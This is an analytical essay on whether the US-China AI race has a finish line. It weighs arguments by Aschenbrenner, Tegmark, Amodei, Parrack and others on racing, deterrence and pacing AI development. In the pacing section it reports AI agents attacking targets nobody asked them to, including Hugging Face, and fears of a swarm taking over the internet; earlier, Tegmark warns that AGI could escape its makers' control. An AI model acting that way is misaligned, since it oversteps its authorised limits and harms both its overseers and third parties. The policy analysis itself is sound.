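The technology writer Dan Wang doubts that the United States could act in time. In his *2025 letter*, he says that China is behind in AI "but not by years" and that its laboratories are well placed to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence. He expects the United States to lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless the advantage is immediately decisive.

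That monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949, about eight times as long as the lag in the example, yet the United States did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own nuclear weapon. Mateusz notes that it also did not attack Moscow in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s. These cases are better evidence about whether the United States was willing to stop its rivals than about whether it was able to. A nuclear attack would have killed enormous numbers of people, and a president might be much more willing to order an operation that only wrecked China's data centres.

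Mateusz considers that option too. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. It took years to prepare and required detailed intelligence about its target. China has more technical experts than Iran and would have strong reasons to guard its AI programme. Since he wrote in May 2025, AI models have broken into real companies' systems during security tests, so the hacking itself has become easier. But the leader would still have to find every important data centre, including any secret ones, and keep them all out of action. A single successful attack would put the follower further behind, but it could rebuild.

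China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have in 1991. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could neutralize them with sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each missile China could launch. Arbel and Tokson reply that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks and would be hard to disable by hacking. This is a good objection to hacking, but it applies less to drones and sensors. Still, the United States would have to build and deploy those, probably within months and without China noticing. The American president would then have to trust untested technology to find nearly every warhead, since even a few that survived could destroy several cities.

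If China's leaders thought the United States was about to gain complete dominance, they might attack before month 6, while they still could. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed relying on a milder version of this threat, in which countries deter each other from seeking dominance by being ready to sabotage each other's AI projects. Rivals have more reason to stop the leading country when a decisive advantage looks more achievable.

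Amodei's entente would win by bargaining, but China has little reason to accept a permanent settlement if it expects to catch up in six months. The coalition would have to either make the lag much longer, which is why the plan depends on withholding chips, or back its offer with a threat. The plan would then come close to the forced subordination that Arbel and Tokson say officials should defend openly. The Soviet collapse in 1991 was not quite a finish line either. Russia kept its nuclear weapons, and Amodei writes that the world now seems headed for a second Cold War.

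### A finish line with no human winner

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, accepts that the race has a finish line but thinks crossing it would be a disaster for everyone. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) calls the entente strategy a "suicide race". He argues that the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that in this race both sides lose massively if either one finishes. People are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, he reasons, so the first country to build it would probably lose power to its own machines.

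The argument depends on that order of events. If researchers learned to control superintelligence before anyone built it, the race could again have a winner. Aschenbrenner also takes the danger seriously, and wants the United States to have a large enough lead to slow down at critical moments. He writes that a two-year lead could make all the difference, while a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. The current estimates put the lead at three to seven months, much closer to two months than to two years.

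Tegmark concludes that the only winning move is not to play, and recommends developing AI tools that people can control while holding back AGI until its makers can show that it is safe. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* explains that governments might race anyway, preferring a high chance of catastrophe to certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty. But coming second means certain defeat only if the country in second place can't catch up. A government that expected to catch up a few months later would have much less reason to take that risk.

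## If the race never ends, does being ahead matter less or more?

Some people accept that AI competition has no finish line but conclude that the United States has to race anyway, because falling behind is never safe in an endless contest.

*AI Race*, by Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch in the newsletter ChinaTalk, distinguishes definite races from indefinite ones. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a clear finish line, the order at the halfway point doesn't matter, and the winner stays the winner. An indefinite race has no clear finish line, either side can reverse any gain or loss, and position matters the whole way. The article illustrates this with the joke about two hikers and a bear, in which one hiker stops to put on running shoes because he only has to outrun the other hiker, not the bear.

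### Staying ahead at all times

Their historical example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Germany passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to enlarge its fleet. In 1906 Britain unveiled HMS Dreadnought, which was faster and had far more guns than other battleships, and both countries rushed to build ships like it. Winston Churchill joked that the Admiralty had demanded six new battleships, the economists had offered four, and the government had compromised on eight. Neither country got so far ahead that the other could not catch up.

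The naval race shows that a contest can be real, expensive and dangerous without an endpoint. But it is odd evidence for running harder, since both countries paid for leads that did not last and went to war in 1914 anyway. They were also partly building the wrong things, so a country could lead throughout by the measure everyone was watching and still be unprepared. According to an editor's note in the article, navies had underinvested in submarines before that war, and aircraft carriers surprised many people in the next one.

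Prasad and Welch also cite the economic historian Mark Harrison on the Second World War. German and Japanese forces had the technological edge in the early years, but the Allies' larger economies eventually overwhelmed them. That is a good argument for having a strong economy, but it does little to show that a country must always lead, because the Allies were behind for years and still won.

Prasad and Welch's more worrying claim is that China might attack Taiwan if its leaders saw that they had drawn level with the United States and did not expect this to last. They call this now-or-never pressure "temporal claustrophobia", a term from the historian Nick Mulder. One of his examples is Japan, whose leaders attacked the United States in 1941 because they expected their country to become more dependent on it.

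In 1941, however, Japan attacked a stronger country because it expected its own position to get worse. A fast-growing American lead in AI could put China under the same pressure. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, makes this point in *The Race to What?* (2026), citing a warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. The Taiwan argument is therefore a reason to worry about sudden changes in either direction, and it doesn't clearly support Prasad and Welch's advice to widen the lead.

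### What a temporary lead is worth

In *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng (2025) takes a position between theirs and the critics'. He wrote it a week after the White House published its Action Plan. He expects AI to improve continuously, with "no single finish line", and thinks that any announcement of AGI will be more of a marketing milestone than a technical one. He contrasts AI with the Olympic 100 metres, where a slight difference in speed decides who gets gold, and expects an advantage in AI to bring a proportionate gain in economic growth and national power.

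A six-month lead is worth whatever a country can do with each new capability before its rival has it too. For most commercial uses, this fits Ng's view well, because a factory that gets better software six months before its rivals makes somewhat more money. He also points out that many countries benefited from electricity and the internet without taking anything from each other.

The military value of a lead may not be proportionate to its length. Six months of sole access to a new cyberweapon could be worth almost nothing or a great deal, depending on whether the other side can defend itself. Bauschard therefore wants people who warn of a Chinese lead to name the capability, say whether it works outside a benchmark, and explain why countermeasures would fail. Military capabilities can also depend on more than AI. AI-driven drones, for example, need minerals, factories and trained engineers.

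### Victory by market share

Officials can still define winning as reaching a target by a certain date. At a technology summit on 10 June 2025, David Sacks said that if American technology made up "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years, "that means that we won", according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*. Compute is the computing power that runs AI. Five weeks later in Pittsburgh, he spoke of American companies having 80 percent of the market. If the Chinese company Huawei had that share instead, he said, it would mean "we did something very, very wrong", according to Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025).

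In September 2025 his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan agreed that "the metric is market share". But Axios's *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) called calculating that share a major complication. The United States can be close to winning by one measure while losing by another. By Kahl's figures, American firms controlled about 70 percent of the world's computing capacity in January 2026, not far short of Sacks's target. But people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months, far more than its rivals, according to Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

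The choice of measure also affects policy. Selling Nvidia chips to China helps the US if the goal is for American technology to make up most of the world's computing power, but hurts it if the goal is to have better AI than China. Sacks recognized this conflict, saying he didn't want advanced chips going to adversaries but that "we also have to care about market share".

Winning market share could still count as a victory even if a country can lose it again, just as a party wins an election even though it must face the voters again. Sacks's five-year deadline makes his definition workable, but the contest would continue after it. A lead in market share would be closer to a finish line if customers could not easily leave, but Arbel and Tokson doubt that users of AI models are locked in. They see few network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, and they cite industry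 commentators who say that users switch models to save money or effort.

### What the critics would do instead

Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, but only in the way a lead in any other global industry is. They want the government to weigh the costs and benefits of regulating AI as it does for prescription drugs, coal plants, toxic chemicals and cars. Officials who believe that winning brings a permanent advantage can justify almost any risk. Hegseth, for example, has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite share human goals. If the advantage is temporary, they have to show that it is worth the danger.

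Arbel and Tokson are right about that, but their approach does not settle how strict the rules should be. A cost-benefit analysis could include the chance that China would use a short lead to attack Taiwan. An analyst persuaded by Prasad and Welch could give that chance a lot of weight, but would at least have to defend the estimate.

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who wrote the Asia Society essay, would put more effort into using AI widely and less into racing to AGI. He says the best Chinese models perform within a few percent of American ones at about a tenth of the price. He also says the American armed forces can take more than 12 months to approve a model for national security work. If China is only three to seven months behind, it could have an equivalent model before American forces are allowed to use theirs.

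Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. In his version, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China collects hares by putting AI into factories and hospitals. The analogy assumes that one country cannot reach superintelligence alone, which people who expect a decisive strategic advantage deny.

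Graylin, a leading critic of the finish line, rejects the idea of winning but still recommends the space race as a model for AI. He favors it because it produced useful technology for the whole economy, whereas an arms race depends on secrecy and denial.

In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he also calls the claim that China would speed ahead if America slowed down "complete BS." He argues in his essay that China regulates AI heavily and makes its companies get permission to buy American chips. But Beijing may restrict those purchases to help its own chipmakers, which would be a way of competing rather than slowing down.

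### Can race talk justify itself?

Apollo's budget fell once engineers had finished the job, but a race without an end has no obvious date for spending to stop. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, describe how talk of a race and spending on it can increase each other. They compared how four groups discussed DeepSeek in the months after it released R1 in January 2025: the US government, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, Reddit users, and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

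American officials saw the Nvidia chips behind R1 as a leak in the export controls, while Xinhuanet saw them as a sign that a blockade had failed. Reddit users mostly discussed Nvidia's share price, after the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. That dependence gives Sacks's measure some support, because it suggests that customers find it harder to leave a chip supplier than a model supplier.

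Liu and Widder argue that people use claims about a race to authorise spending, restrictions and new institutions, then cite these as proof that the race is real. R1 performed well with far less computing power than experts had assumed it would need. American officials responded by arguing for building data centres faster, though one might have expected them to want fewer.

The comparison is good evidence that the race story can survive surprising news, but weaker evidence that the story causes the spending. Cheaper AI can increase demand so much that companies need more data centres in total, which would give them a reason to build even without rivalry with China. People who post on Reddit and Zhihu are also not typical of either country's public. Liu and Widder go too far when they deny that the race is a fact the commentary describes. The two countries do compete for customers and military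 advantage, regardless of how people describe it.

### The pacing debate

The question became practical in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's two reasons were that AI was speeding up the research that produces its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

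Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

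Amodei argues that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, because a Chinese lead would put Beijing "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". He still wants Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. But he writes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, and current estimates put the American lead at only three to seven months. On those estimates, if American companies slowed down by a year, China would pass them unless it slowed down too or chip controls lengthened the American lead.

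The Chinese government noticed the conflict between asking for China's cooperation and restricting its access to chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony". Technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's help with pacing AI development while openly trying to widen the American lead.

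China has good reason to be wary of a deal to slow down. If both countries slowed equally, whichever was ahead at signing would stay ahead, so the agreement would work a little like a finish line. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and think the United States must be ready to use threats to bring about a mutual one. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 suggests that unequal deals can be made but may not last. Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than Britain or the United States, then gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

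Leavy objects that slowing down would help China. He sees two ways to win the race, owning the downloadable models that everyone else builds on or reaching superintelligence first, and thinks Amodei's plan endangers both. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) favours regulation but does not trust the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public.

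### Can America afford to slow down?

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, argues that it can. By pacing, Parrack means running AI research below full speed, for instance by capping the computing power spent on it, while continuing to deploy AI. The American lead in research is only a few months, but the country has about nine times as much computing power as China. (Kahl's figures imply about seven.)

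A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because doubling the number of experiments does not double the rate of progress. America could therefore use some of its lead to work on safety and security, then match China's speed with a fraction of its own computing power. If China put half of its computing power into research and America, with nine times as much in total, matched that amount, America would have enough left to run 17 times as much AI in its economy and armed forces.

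Pacing might not cause much delay. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Parrack also wants time to protect laboratories from spies.

Parrack considers three objections to using America's lead for safety. First, China might pool its computing power when America can't, which matters because one American company's advantage is much smaller than the country's. Beijing had made no concerted attempt to do this by the spring. Second, export controls might fail, and American policy on them has been erratic. Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, then tightened restrictions just before meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Third, America might lose its lead by accident. This seems the most serious objection, because neither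 country knows exactly how good the other's unreleased models are.

How much an accident would matter depends on what China could do with a lead of a few months. The arguments about racing and pacing rest on different assumptions about this.

| Argument | Does the race need an end? |
|---|---|
| Leavy: slowing down helps China win | Yes. Reaching superintelligence first must settle the contest, or the leading platform must keep its users |
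| Amodei: slow down, but by no more than the lead | Not quite. There must be a period when a Chinese lead could bring military dominance |
| Prasad and Welch: never fall behind | No, but a short Chinese lead must be able to cause lasting harm |
| Parrack: computing power makes pacing affordable | No. It works best in a long contest, where a lost lead can be regained |
| Arbel and Tokson: weigh costs and benefits as usual | No. A permanent prize would make their case much harder |

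### Where the talks stand

Amodei still opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but welcomes a new hotline on which the two governments can report AI incidents. Trump and Xi agreed to set up a safety channel in Washington in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, which applies the name of one possible finish line to the whole field.

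The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Michelle Ng reported that they had not resolved their disputes over AI chips and export controls (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

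None of the announced agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen and were both very interested in it, but they did not go into how to define it.
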